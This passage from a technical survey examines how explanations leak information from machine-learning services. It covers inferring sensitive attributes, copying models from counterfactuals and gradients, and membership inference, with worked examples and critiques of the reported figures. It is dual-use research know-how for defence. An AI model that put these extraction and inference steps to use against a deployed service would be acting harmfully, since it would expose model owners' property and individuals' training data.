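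Duddu and Boutet attacked neural networks trained on four datasets, about income, reoffending, law students and credit-card customers. They tested one setting where the model's inputs included race and sex, and another where the developer had left them out. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who have the attribute) with recall (the share of people with the attribute whom the attack flags).

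The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four datasets. The first row comes from an earlier attack that used only predictions.

| What the attacker uses | Race, included | Sex, included | Race, left out | Sex, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
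| SmoothGrad | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

When the model uses an attribute such as sex, explanations help outsiders infer it. In a linear model, if sex is coded as 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5, its SHAP score is either $-0.5w$ or $+0.5w$, where $w$ is the model's weight on sex. Anyone who has seen a few examples can tell the person's sex from the sign.

Duddu and Boutet conclude that their attack also works better on explanations than on predictions when the developer leaves the attribute out. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reuses the attack and repeats the finding that it works in this setting. But the averages for explanations and predictions are nearly the same in this setting, and the attack does slightly worse with GradientSHAP than with predictions. Adding predictions to the explanations didn't consistently improve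 the attack either.

The F1 score also makes weak attacks look strong. If 60% of people in a dataset have an attribute, an attacker who flags everyone gets a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. For sex in the credit-card data, the attacks on explanations had a precision of about 0.6 and F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.74, even when sex was one of the model's inputs. If about 60% of the people in that data are of the sex being flagged, these attacks did no better than flagging everyone.

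When the developer leaves sex out, the service calculates the explanation only from the other features, such as occupation and working hours, so one record's explanation can't reveal more about that person's sex than those features already do. The risk is to someone whose features are secret but whose explanation gets out. To measure that risk, researchers would need to compare the attack with a classifier that predicts sex directly from the features, but Duddu and Boutet don't report that comparison.

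## How counterfactual explanations locate the decision boundary

A counterfactual explanation gives the caller a nearby input from across the decision boundary, whereas LIME and SHAP scores describe how much each feature influenced an output. If the counterfactual is the nearest one possible, it lies on the boundary, and the step from the submitted input to the counterfactual shows the boundary's orientation at that point.

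### One answer from a linear classifier

Suppose a lender approves applicants when the logit $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ is positive. An applicant at $(3, 4)$ has a logit of 20, so the lender approves, and a counterfactual shows the smallest change that would have led to a refusal. The shortest route to the boundary runs straight across it, parallel to the weight vector $w = (3, 4)$. With $b = -5$, the nearest boundary point is

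$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = (3, 4) - \frac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The outsider sees only $(3, 4)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The step between them is $(-2.4, -3.2)$, which has length 4 and is parallel to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The boundary is therefore a line of the form $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = c$, and since it passes through $(0.6, 0.8)$, $c$ must be 1. This is the lender's own equation divided by 5. (The applicant's features happen to equal the weights here, but the step would be parallel to $w$ for any applicant.)

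With one explanation and one label to show which side of the boundary means approval, the outsider can now predict every decision the lender will make. Only the scale of the weights is still unknown, so the outsider can't calculate probabilities. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact counterfactual is enough for any number of features, as long as the service measures distance with a differentiable norm, such as ordinary straight-line distance.

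For a nonlinear model, one reply describes only part of the boundary. The small ReLU network from the start of the report refuses an applicant with income 2 and debt 1.3, and the nearest counterfactual is at about $(2.03, 1.21)$. The step is parallel to $(2, -5)$, the input gradient in that region, so the outsider learns the line that forms the boundary where debt is above 1. The reply also shows that the network would refuse every applicant closer to $(2, 1.3)$ than the counterfactual is, but it doesn't show that the boundary bends at a debt of 1. With enough exact counterfactuals, an outsider can approximate a curved boundary with flat pieces. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) does this for smooth convex boundaries.

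### Why practical counterfactuals reveal less

Advice is easier to follow when it involves changing few features. A service can encourage such *sparse* counterfactuals by measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes. In the linear example, lowering the second feature by 5 reaches the boundary at $(3, -1)$, whereas reaching it through the first feature requires lowering that feature by 6.67, so the service returns $(3, -1)$. The outsider learns one boundary point and which feature has the larger weight, but not the slope of the boundary.

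A second query at $(0, 0)$ returns $(0, 1.25)$, and the line through the two replies is the boundary. A badly chosen query, such as $(3, 0)$, would return $(3, -1)$ again. Otto and colleagues' procedure avoids this by using one query to learn which direction the service moves inputs, then choosing starting points that lead to different points on the boundary. It needs $p + 1$ counterfactuals for $p$ features, or 785 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. An outsider who receives only logits needs the same number of queries, so sparse counterfactuals lose most of their advantage for a linear model.

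Some services return a point slightly beyond the boundary, so that the advice still works if the applicant's figures change a little. If the lender adds a margin of 1, the counterfactual for $(3, 4)$ moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 0)$. An outsider who knows the margin can subtract it. Otherwise, they can ask for the counterfactual of $(0, 0)$, which is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and take the midpoint of the two replies to recover the boundary point $(0.6, 0.8)$.

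Other requirements are harder to undo. A service may rule out changes to a person's age, or return only realistic inputs, so its answer may not be the nearest point on the boundary. Some generators return an existing record, which may be another person's data. Many generators use heuristics that don't guarantee the nearest answer. Otto and colleagues' theorems don't cover any of these cases because they assume exact answers and continuous features that can take any value.

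Generators that offer several diverse counterfactuals can return points especially far from the boundary. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows two counterfactuals for a 33-year-old woman whose predicted income is at most 50,000 dollars a year. One gives her a doctorate, a capital gain of 33,703 dollars and one fewer working hour per week. The other changes her occupation and gives her a capital gain of 99,985 dollars and a capital loss of 4,333 dollars. Neither looks like the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the changes give little information about the direction of the boundary.

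### Using counterfactuals as training examples

An outsider can still use such replies without doing any geometry. In Aïvodji and colleagues' attack, the outsider submits a set of records, collects a label and a counterfactual for each, and trains a surrogate on the records and counterfactuals. The target models were small neural networks. DiCE, which generates diverse counterfactuals, was set to return one per query in the main tests. The table shows fidelity on Adult, a census dataset about income.

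| What the outsider has | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, and records like the training data | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| Counterfactuals, and knowledge of how each feature is distributed | 1,000 | about 93% |
| Counterfactuals, and random inputs | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Labels only, and records like the training data | 8,059 | 81% |

Knowing the target's architecture made little difference, and asking for several counterfactuals per query raised fidelity further.

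The comparison with labels alone probably exaggerates what the counterfactuals contribute. About 76% of the people in the Adult dataset earn at most 50,000 dollars, and the label-only surrogate was right 76.06% of the time, so it may have given almost everyone that answer. If so, the 81% is the share of people to whom the target gives the same answer, and the attack with random inputs did only slightly better than a constant guess.

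Class balance could explain part of the gap too. Every counterfactual has the opposite label to its query, so the surrogate's training examples are split evenly between the two classes. An outsider with 8,059 labelled records could balance the classes without any explanations, for instance by giving more weight to the rarer one. Still, the 93% result shows that a thousand counterfactual queries can produce a close copy.

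### Asking from both sides

Training a surrogate on both queries and counterfactuals can misplace its boundary, a problem that *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) calls decision boundary shift. Counterfactuals are usually close to the true boundary, but the original queries may be far from it, and a surrogate tends to place its boundary about halfway between examples with different labels. In the linear example with a margin of 1, the halfway point between $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$ is $(1.5, 2)$, which is 1.5 units from the true boundary.

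DualCF submits each counterfactual as a new query and trains on the two replies. In the example, the replies are $(0, 0)$ and $(1.2, 1.6)$, which are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so placing the boundary halfway between them is correct. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy a linear classifier exactly.

They then tested DualCF on neural networks trained on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, about credit and housing, and averaged the results over 100 runs. It produced the most faithful surrogates when queries were few, and its results varied less with the choice of starting records. Its advantage shrank with more queries, because an attacker can eventually map the boundary well from plain labels alone. Each starting record takes two explanation requests, which matters if the service limits or charges for them.

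A lender may give counterfactuals only to people it refuses. Submitting a counterfactual then returns an approval with no explanation, so DualCF no longer works. Dissanayake and Dutta designed their attack for this one-sided case.

### Recovering decision trees exactly

Decision trees split the input space with thresholds on single features, such as "income above 3". Their boundaries consist of flat pieces at right angles to one another, and so do those of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, exploit this shape to recover the model's function exactly:

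1. Start with the whole input space as one box, and ask for the nearest counterfactual to its centre.
2. See which features changed. Their new values are thresholds in the model, so cut the box there.
3. For each smaller box, ask for the nearest counterfactual to its centre that lies inside the same box.
4. If there is none, the model gives the whole box one label, and that box is finished.

In the paper's example, the input space is a square with sides of length 1. The counterfactual for the centre, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is $(0.5, 0.4)$, which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. Searching above this line reveals another threshold, at 0.7 on the first feature.

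Khouna and colleagues copied random forests of 5 to 100 trees with perfect fidelity, using 74 to 148 queries on average. Some had over 9,000 nodes. However, the forests were all trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with only three yes-or-no features and two whole-number features. These allow so few distinct inputs that a large forest can reduce to a simple function. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of boxes the thresholds create, and five features with 20 thresholds each can create about four million.

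The attack also needs a service that accepts any box the outsider chooses, finds the nearest counterfactual within it, and reliably reports when none exists. Khouna and colleagues used an exact optimisation program for this. As Magara and colleagues point out, explanation services rarely offer such restricted searches. An interface that lets applicants limit how far each feature may change would come closer to offering them.

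Exact counterfactuals are less useful than approximate ones to an outsider who only wants training examples. When Khouna and colleagues repeated the attacks of Aïvodji and Wang on tree models, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals usually produced better surrogates than exact ones. The researchers suggest that the approximate counterfactuals are more varied and don't all lie next to the boundary. A service that replaces exact counterfactuals with approximate ones may therefore block the geometric attacks but help attacks that train a surrogate.

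### Distance as a sign of membership

The distance from a record to its counterfactual may also reveal whether the record was in the training data. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so they may end up farther from it than similar records that weren't used in training. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents two attacks based on this idea that need only one counterfactual per record and no prediction scores.

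The simpler attack flags a record as a member if its counterfactual is farther away than some threshold. The other also estimates how much this distance varies when the record is not a member. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data without the record, measures the distance to its counterfactual in each, and fits a bell curve to the logarithms of these distances. The attacker flags the record if its distance in the target model would be unusually large for a non-member.

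In tests on data from fields such as lending, healthcare and law, the attacks worked best when the model had overfitted its training data and the records had many features. On data with enough features, they beat attacks that use the model's prediction error.

The distance from a record to its nearest counterfactual doesn't always add to what the prediction reveals. For a linear classifier, this distance is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, the size of the logit divided by a constant. In the example, it is $20/5 = 4$. A service that returns probabilities therefore already reveals which records are farther from the boundary. For nonlinear models, the distance may not be proportional to the size of the logit, so the counterfactual could contain additional information.

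In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with and without counterfactuals. One target was a neural network that predicts whether a person's eyes are open from brain-wave readings (EEG). The attacker trained shadow models on the service's replies, then trained a classifier to separate members (records in the target's training data) from non-members. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, but precision, the share of flagged records that were members, rose only from 70% to 71%.

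Ezzeddine and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the attack finding more of the members. But an attack can also find more members by flagging more records overall, including non-members. Against a version of the model with strong privacy protection, the attack without counterfactuals was right only 26% of the time. That would happen if about 74% of the tested records were members and the attack called nearly every record a non-member. In that case, calling every record a member would be 74% accurate, and the 77% would be much less impressive. The study also leaves out Pawelczyk and colleagues' distance threshold, because the threshold's performance depends heavily on the generator and on how the features are scaled. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from distance.

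The generator can even reverse the signal, so that members have nearer counterfactuals than non-members. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) handles this by first querying records whose membership the attacker already knows, then using them to set both the threshold and which side of it indicates membership. About 30 of these records are enough for the attack to work, though it does best with about 100. Each new record then takes a single query, and the attacker needs no shadow models. The paper tests the attack on LIME explanations and on counterfactuals for tables and images, and reports success rates of up to 0.95.

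## Training a copy with the help of explanations

Researchers have recovered exact weights only for fairly small networks. To copy a large one, an outsider trains a surrogate on the service's replies. AUTOLYCUS and the counterfactual attacks use explanations to find good training examples. An outsider can also train the surrogate to reproduce the explanations, so it learns more from each reply.

### Matching outputs and gradients

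Normally, an outsider sends inputs to the target model and adjusts the surrogate until its outputs agree. Milli and colleagues also make the input gradients agree. For a target $f$ and a surrogate $\hat f$, their training minimises

$$\ell_J(x) = \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\ell_M(x).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two gradients. The second, $\ell_M$, is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

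The toy lender shows what the gradient term adds. Its logit is $2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1$, which gives 2 for the applicant at $(3, 1)$. A surrogate with the logit $x_1 - 1$ also gives 2 for this applicant, so training on this output alone would not change it. But the surrogate does not use debt and would approve an applicant at $(2, 3)$, whom the lender refuses. The lender's gradient is $(2, -3)$ and the surrogate's is $(1, 0)$, so the gradient term is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. Reducing this term to zero gives the surrogate the correct weights, and the output then determines the constant.

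More generally, for a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta.$$

A surrogate that matches the target's output and gradient at $x$ also roughly matches the target at every nearby input, whichever features change. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the gradient of one class score gives 784 slopes, one per pixel, while the score itself is a single value. In a ReLU network, the linear approximation built from the output and gradient is exact within the linear region that contains $x$ and may fail outside it.

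Training on gradients takes more computation because the software must calculate how each weight affects the surrogate's own gradient. The extra computation runs on the outsider's machine and requires no additional queries.

### How many queries gradient matching saves

Milli and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles. They trained three target models on each. The MNIST targets were a one-layer network, a two-layer ReLU network and a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 they used the same convolutional design and two much larger standard ones, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The outsider had 10,000 other images from the same collection, without labels.

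The surrogate of the convolutional MNIST network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only predictions. For the same design on CIFAR-10, it took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients helped less for VGG11 and ResNet-18, reducing the queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of about 10.

The table shows the factor by which gradients reduced the number of queries. A dash means that Milli and colleagues give no factor.

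| Target model | Same architecture, real images | Different architecture, real images | Same architecture, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 784 | 100 (two-layer surrogate) | 784 |
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 10 at first (one-layer surrogate) | at least 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100 | – | at least 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | at least 100 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 10 | very little (ResNet-18 surrogate) | – |
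| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 10 (VGG11 surrogate) | – |

Milli and colleagues conclude that the saving depends on the complexity of the model rather than the difficulty of the task. A likely reason is that larger networks usually have smaller cells.

An outsider who doesn't know the target's architecture has to guess it. In the MNIST tests, gradients helped more when the surrogate was more complex than the target. A one-layer surrogate can't represent a two-layer network, however much gradient information it gets. On CIFAR-10, gradients helped a VGG11 surrogate copy ResNet-18 but barely helped a ResNet-18 surrogate copy VGG11. This result is harder to explain because Milli and colleagues are unsure which architecture is more complex.

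The last column covers an outsider who has no suitable images and submits Gaussian noise instead. A surrogate of the convolutional MNIST network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional surrogate reached 50% after 10 gradient queries but only 11% after 10,000 ordinary ones, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A target's gradients on noise evidently contain more information that helps classify real images than its predictions on noise, which contain little.

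SmoothGrad offered practically no protection in the main experiments. Surrogates trained on its averaged gradients did about as well as those trained on raw ones, although Milli and colleagues had chosen the amount of smoothing to produce the clearest maps, not to help the attack.

Gradients reduce the number of requests an outsider needs, but not necessarily the amount of data returned. Ten gradients for MNIST images contain 7,840 numbers if each reply covers one class and 78,400 if it covers all ten, while a thousand ordinary replies of ten probabilities contain 10,000 in total. Fewer requests still help the outsider, since services usually limit or charge for them. Milli and colleagues measured the surrogate's accuracy on the task but not how closely it matched the target, so their results don't show how often the two models make the same mistakes.

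### Copying a model without any real data

Random noise is a poor substitute for real images when the target is a large network, so data-free attacks train a second network, a *generator*, to produce useful queries. The generator turns random numbers into an image, which the attacker submits to both the target and the surrogate. The surrogate learns to reduce the disagreement between their outputs, while the generator learns to produce images that increase it. These images can expose the surrogate's remaining errors even if they don't look like anything recognizable.

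To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $L$ changes when the image $x$ changes. If $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the surrogate's output $\hat y$ and the target's output $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\,\nabla_x \hat f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

The attacker owns the surrogate and can see both outputs, so the only unknown term is $\nabla_x f(x)$, the target's input gradient. An earlier method, DFME (data-free model extraction), estimates the missing information from finite differences, which requires extra queries and loses some accuracy. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) instead takes the gradient from the explanation, so the generator gets exactly the training signal it would get if the attacker could see the target's weights.

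In the lender example, with the surrogate $x_1 - 1$, we can measure disagreement as the absolute difference between the two logits. At $(1, 1)$ the lender's logit is −2 and the surrogate's is 0, so the disagreement is 2. The surrogate's gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the explanation supplies the lender's, $(2, -3)$. Subtracting the lender's gradient from the surrogate's gives $(-1, 3)$, so the generator should lower income and raise debt. Moving to $(0.9, 1.3)$ increases the disagreement to 3. Without the explanation, the attacker would have had to find out by trial and error that debt matters.

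On CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, MEGEX produced a surrogate with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% in the MEGEX researchers' own run of DFME. The paper that introduced DFME reported 88.1%, which would reduce MEGEX's advantage from 11.7 points to 4.2. Oksuz and colleagues give slightly different figures, apparently from a later version of the work, in which MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to match DFME's accuracy with 20 million.

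Gradients did not help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They also did not help when the attack measured disagreement by KL divergence, which compares probabilities, instead of by differences between logits.

MEGEX also assumes that the service returns the gradient of every class score, because its formula uses all of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means ten gradients of 3,072 numbers each. An explanation usually covers only one class, often the predicted one. If the service let callers choose the class but explained only one per request, each image used to train the generator could take up to ten requests. The surrogate's own training steps use only predictions, so they would need no more requests than before.

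### Data-free copying with processed gradients

Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, gave the attack SmoothGrad and integrated gradients instead of raw gradients. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet-34 with 95.54% accuracy. Raw gradients quickly produced an accurate surrogate, but with SmoothGrad the surrogate reached only about 60% accuracy when the service averaged gradients over 25 noisy copies of the input, and about 40% when it used one or ten. An outsider would do better to ignore these explanations and run DFME.

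This differs from the result of Milli and colleagues, who found that SmoothGrad worked as well as raw gradients. Their outsider had real images and used the gradients as an additional training target. In MEGEX the gradient determines which images the generator makes, so an error in it affects all the images used to train the surrogate. The task also matters, since on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, SmoothGrad did about as well as raw gradients, but so did DFME, which uses no explanations.

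For integrated gradients, the attack estimated the raw gradient from the difference between the responses to two queries on the same ray, an image and a slightly brighter copy. The surrogate reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10, and the attack did worse than the other methods on Fashion-MNIST too. Miura and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the networks, whose cells may be too small to contain both points.

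Their settings suggest another cause. They computed each integral from 50 points and used a step of $10^{-8}$. A step this small moves hardly any of the 50 points into a new cell. If the service explains logits, the gradients in the sum therefore stay the same, and the attributions grow only because the image is brighter. The subtraction then returns the original attributions, not the gradient at the image. The step may even have been lost to rounding, since 1.00000001 becomes 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural-network software uses by default. The published formula also omits the division by pixel values.

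A larger step would avoid these numerical problems but would average the gradient over many cells, much as SmoothGrad does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well integrated gradients protect a deep network. Oksuz and colleagues list them as useful to the attack on Fashion-MNIST, which may mean that the later version fixed the problem.

On SVHN every method worked, including one that never trained the generator and submitted arbitrary images. Success there says nothing about explanations.

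### Attribution maps as training targets

An outsider can use other explanations in the same way as gradients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the general approach as training a surrogate to match both the target's predictions and its explanations. Matching a coarse map does not determine the surrogate's slope for every pixel, but it may still teach the surrogate which part of a picture matters, for instance that the target recognises a ship by its hull and not by the surrounding water.

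In *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict both the target's output and its attribution map, and tried four attribution methods. Oksuz and colleagues single out the study because it compares attacks with and without explanations within one design, so the difference is closer to marginal leakage than most published figures are. The table shows the largest accuracy gains they list.

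| Image collection | Largest gain from explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 |

The gains on the two simpler collections are probably small because a surrogate trained on predictions alone already does well there. These figures also don't show how many queries the maps save. Oksuz and colleagues note that final accuracy may not show whether an explanation saved ten queries or millions, and recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries.

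*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023), also by Yan and colleagues, combines this idea with a generator, so its attack, DMEAE, needs no real images. DMEAE adds a loss term for the difference between the target's and the surrogate's explanations, which are either Grad-CAM maps or LIME scores. With a ResNet-34 target and a ResNet-18 surrogate, it did better than DFME and another data-free attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

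It is uncertain how much of that improvement came from the explanations. When the researchers distorted them, the attack's accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points. The distorted maps may have kept the structure that the surrogate needed, or the explanations may have contributed little and the attack's advantage may have come from other parts of its design.

Another attack by Yan and colleagues, XaMEA, combines predictions with explanations, and again gained most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested it against services that return no explanations, where the attacker has to generate their own. Oksuz and colleagues report that this preserves part of the advantage. That part must come from making better use of the predictions, as with the substitute Grad-CAM maps in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so only the rest counts as leakage through the explanation.

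The approach also works on graphs, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and chemical bonds are edges. An explanation of a graph model marks the nodes or edges that mattered most. Ma and colleagues' attack, EGSteal, trains the surrogate to agree with these explanations and uses them to guide how it makes more training graphs. On NCI109, a set of chemical compounds, one kind of explanation raised fidelity by 11.59 points over an attack that used only predictions. Oksuz and colleagues report that the gain varied with the explanation method and the architecture. Ma and colleagues tested five architectures.

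### What a copy is worth

A surrogate with a good score may suit some purposes better than others. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on a machine-learning security blog, distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants to stop paying for a service needs an accurate surrogate, and doesn't mind if it corrects some of the original's mistakes. Someone preparing another attack needs high fidelity, because they want to know how the original behaves, including its mistakes.

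Surrogates with equally high fidelity can still disagree with one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examine how much. They copied models for census data, medical images and financial news, using predictions without explanations. They then made thousands of variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, a technique called dropout, and compared the variants' decisions.

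One target predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. With little dropout, the variant that differed most from the original surrogate gave a different answer for 8% to 10% of people. The variants also differed in fairness, both in how often they gave favourable predictions to Black and white people and in how often they recognised people who really had a high income. A stolen copy used by a lender might therefore treat groups of applicants differently from the original, even if the two agreed on most individuals.

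Baltz and colleagues also report much more dramatic figures for *ambiguity*, the share of cases in which at least one variant disagrees with the reference model. For a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96% while ambiguity ranged from about 30% to 74%. But ambiguity rises with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants changed the answer for a random 0.1% of people, any single variant would be almost identical to the reference model, yet over 99% of people would get a different answer from at least one. This can explain why ambiguity reached 100% for a model that predicts whether people have moved house, even though no single variant with little dropout differed noticeably from the reference model.

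An outsider will normally use one surrogate, so the largest difference for any single variant is more relevant to them. For the X-ray model, it was below 4.4%. The variants are also perturbed versions of one surrogate, not the results of separate thefts. Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, since separate attacks with different architectures would probably produce more variety. They didn't test whether matching explanations makes surrogates more alike. Matching gradients should help in principle, because it rules out surrogates that agree with the target at a queried input but have a different slope there.

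Models can also agree on answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Each model read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers recorded how strongly the model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and used the resulting change as that sentence's attribution.

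The researchers measured agreement between two models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median over all pairs was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. When they removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.17.

Part of this gap arises because two models that usually answer correctly will both lean towards yes when the answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which raises $r^2$ for their predictions even if their confidence has nothing else in common. Among questions whose answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. When both models answered these questions correctly, attributions agreed better than predictions, at 0.56 against 0.21. The no questions showed the same reversal.

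These models weren't trained to imitate one another, so a stolen copy might match its target's attributions more closely. Still, the results suggest that an outsider may not be able to explain a closed model by explaining a surrogate that gives the same answers. Chlenski and colleagues tried this approach with Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

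## How explanations show which records a model was trained on

Explanations can help an outsider find out whose records a model was trained on. The distance from a record to its counterfactual can reveal whether the model was trained on that record, because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Attributions can reveal this for the same reason.

### Why a small attribution suggests a member

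Records the model was trained on tend to lie far from its decision boundary, where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 and hardly changes when a feature changes, so its derivatives are small. If all the numbers in a record's explanation are close to zero, the record is somewhat more likely to have been in the training data.

A logistic model shows how fast the derivatives shrink. It turns the logit $w \cdot x + b$ into a probability $p$, and the input gradient of that probability is

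$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,w.$$

The toy lender, with logit $2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1$, is such a model. The table compares two applicants with a debt of 1 each. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between the attributions and their mean.

| | Income 4.3 | Income 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of approval, $p$ | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.02, −0.03) | (0.48, −0.72) |
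| Variance of that gradient | 0.0012 | 0.72 |
| Gradient of the logit | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

The first applicant's attributions are 24 times smaller than the second's. But if the service explains the logit instead, both applicants get the same attributions. The explanation then reveals the model's weights but doesn't show who was in the training data.

With several classes, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ is

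$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $\nabla z_c$ and the gradient again shrinks towards zero. The gradient of a network's logit has no such built-in shrinkage, although it varies from cell to cell and might still differ between members and non-members.

In the logistic model, the size of the gradient depends only on $p$, so someone who already sees the probability learns nothing more about membership from the explanation. The example shows that confident predictions have small gradients, but this is not enough to identify members, because the first applicant may just have a high income. For confidence to indicate membership, the model must be flexible enough to fit individual training records more closely than other people's records.

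### Setting a threshold on the variance

Shokri and colleagues tested this idea by flagging a record as a member if the variance of its explanation fell below a threshold. Half of the records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated the attack up to 100 times per dataset. In some runs they used the best threshold, which requires knowing which records are members, and in others they took the threshold from one or three shadow models. With three shadow models, the attack did almost as well as with the best threshold.

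Two of the six datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are collections of small photographs. The other four cover shoppers' purchases, hospital stays in Texas, the readmission of diabetic patients (Hospital) and census incomes (Adult).

| Data | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Did the gradient's variance reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 100% | 75% | yes |
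| Texas | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | no |
| Hospital | 127 | 64% | 61% | no |
| Adult | 104 | 85% | 85% | no |

The attack failed on the Hospital and Adult models because they were about as accurate on new records as on training records, so there was little memorization to detect. Even attacks that used the model's loss did no better than guessing. The image models had memorized a great deal, but the attack failed on them because the variance of the gradient differs so much from one picture to the next that a single threshold can't separate members from non-members. A neural network that took the whole explanation as input did slightly better than the threshold on Purchase and Texas, but still failed on CIFAR-10, Hospital and Adult.

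Shokri and colleagues tested the effect of the number of features by generating artificial datasets with between 1 and 10,000 features. With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradient was almost unrelated to membership. The relation appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features and then weakened as the model began to fail on its own training records. With few features, the records lie close together, so removing one hardly moves the model's decision boundary. The model can fit each record separately when there are many features, because the records are then far apart. Longer training, which increases overfitting, also made the attack more accurate.

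Integrated gradients gave results close to those for raw gradients. This doesn't follow from the logistic example, because completeness means that the attributions for a more confident prediction must have a larger total. But positive and negative attributions can cancel, so the total doesn't determine their variance.

Attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suggest that these methods query the model on altered inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour reveals little about individual records. They consider this a flaw, because an explanation should show when a model has memorized a record. The evidence that LIME resists the attack is thin, though. LIME is slow to compute, so they tested it only on the Purchase and Texas datasets, with models trained on 1,000 records. The raw-gradient attack also failed on Purchase in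 that test, so only the Texas result suggests that LIME is safer than gradients.

Shokri and colleagues also trained attacks on combinations of the explanation, the predicted probabilities and the loss. Each combination did only as well as its best input alone, and they found no evidence that explanations revealed anything more to an attacker who already had the loss. The logistic model suggests the same. Explanations could still help an attacker in practice, because computing the loss requires the true label and the predicted probability, and some services return only a label and an explanation.

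### Comparing each record with itself

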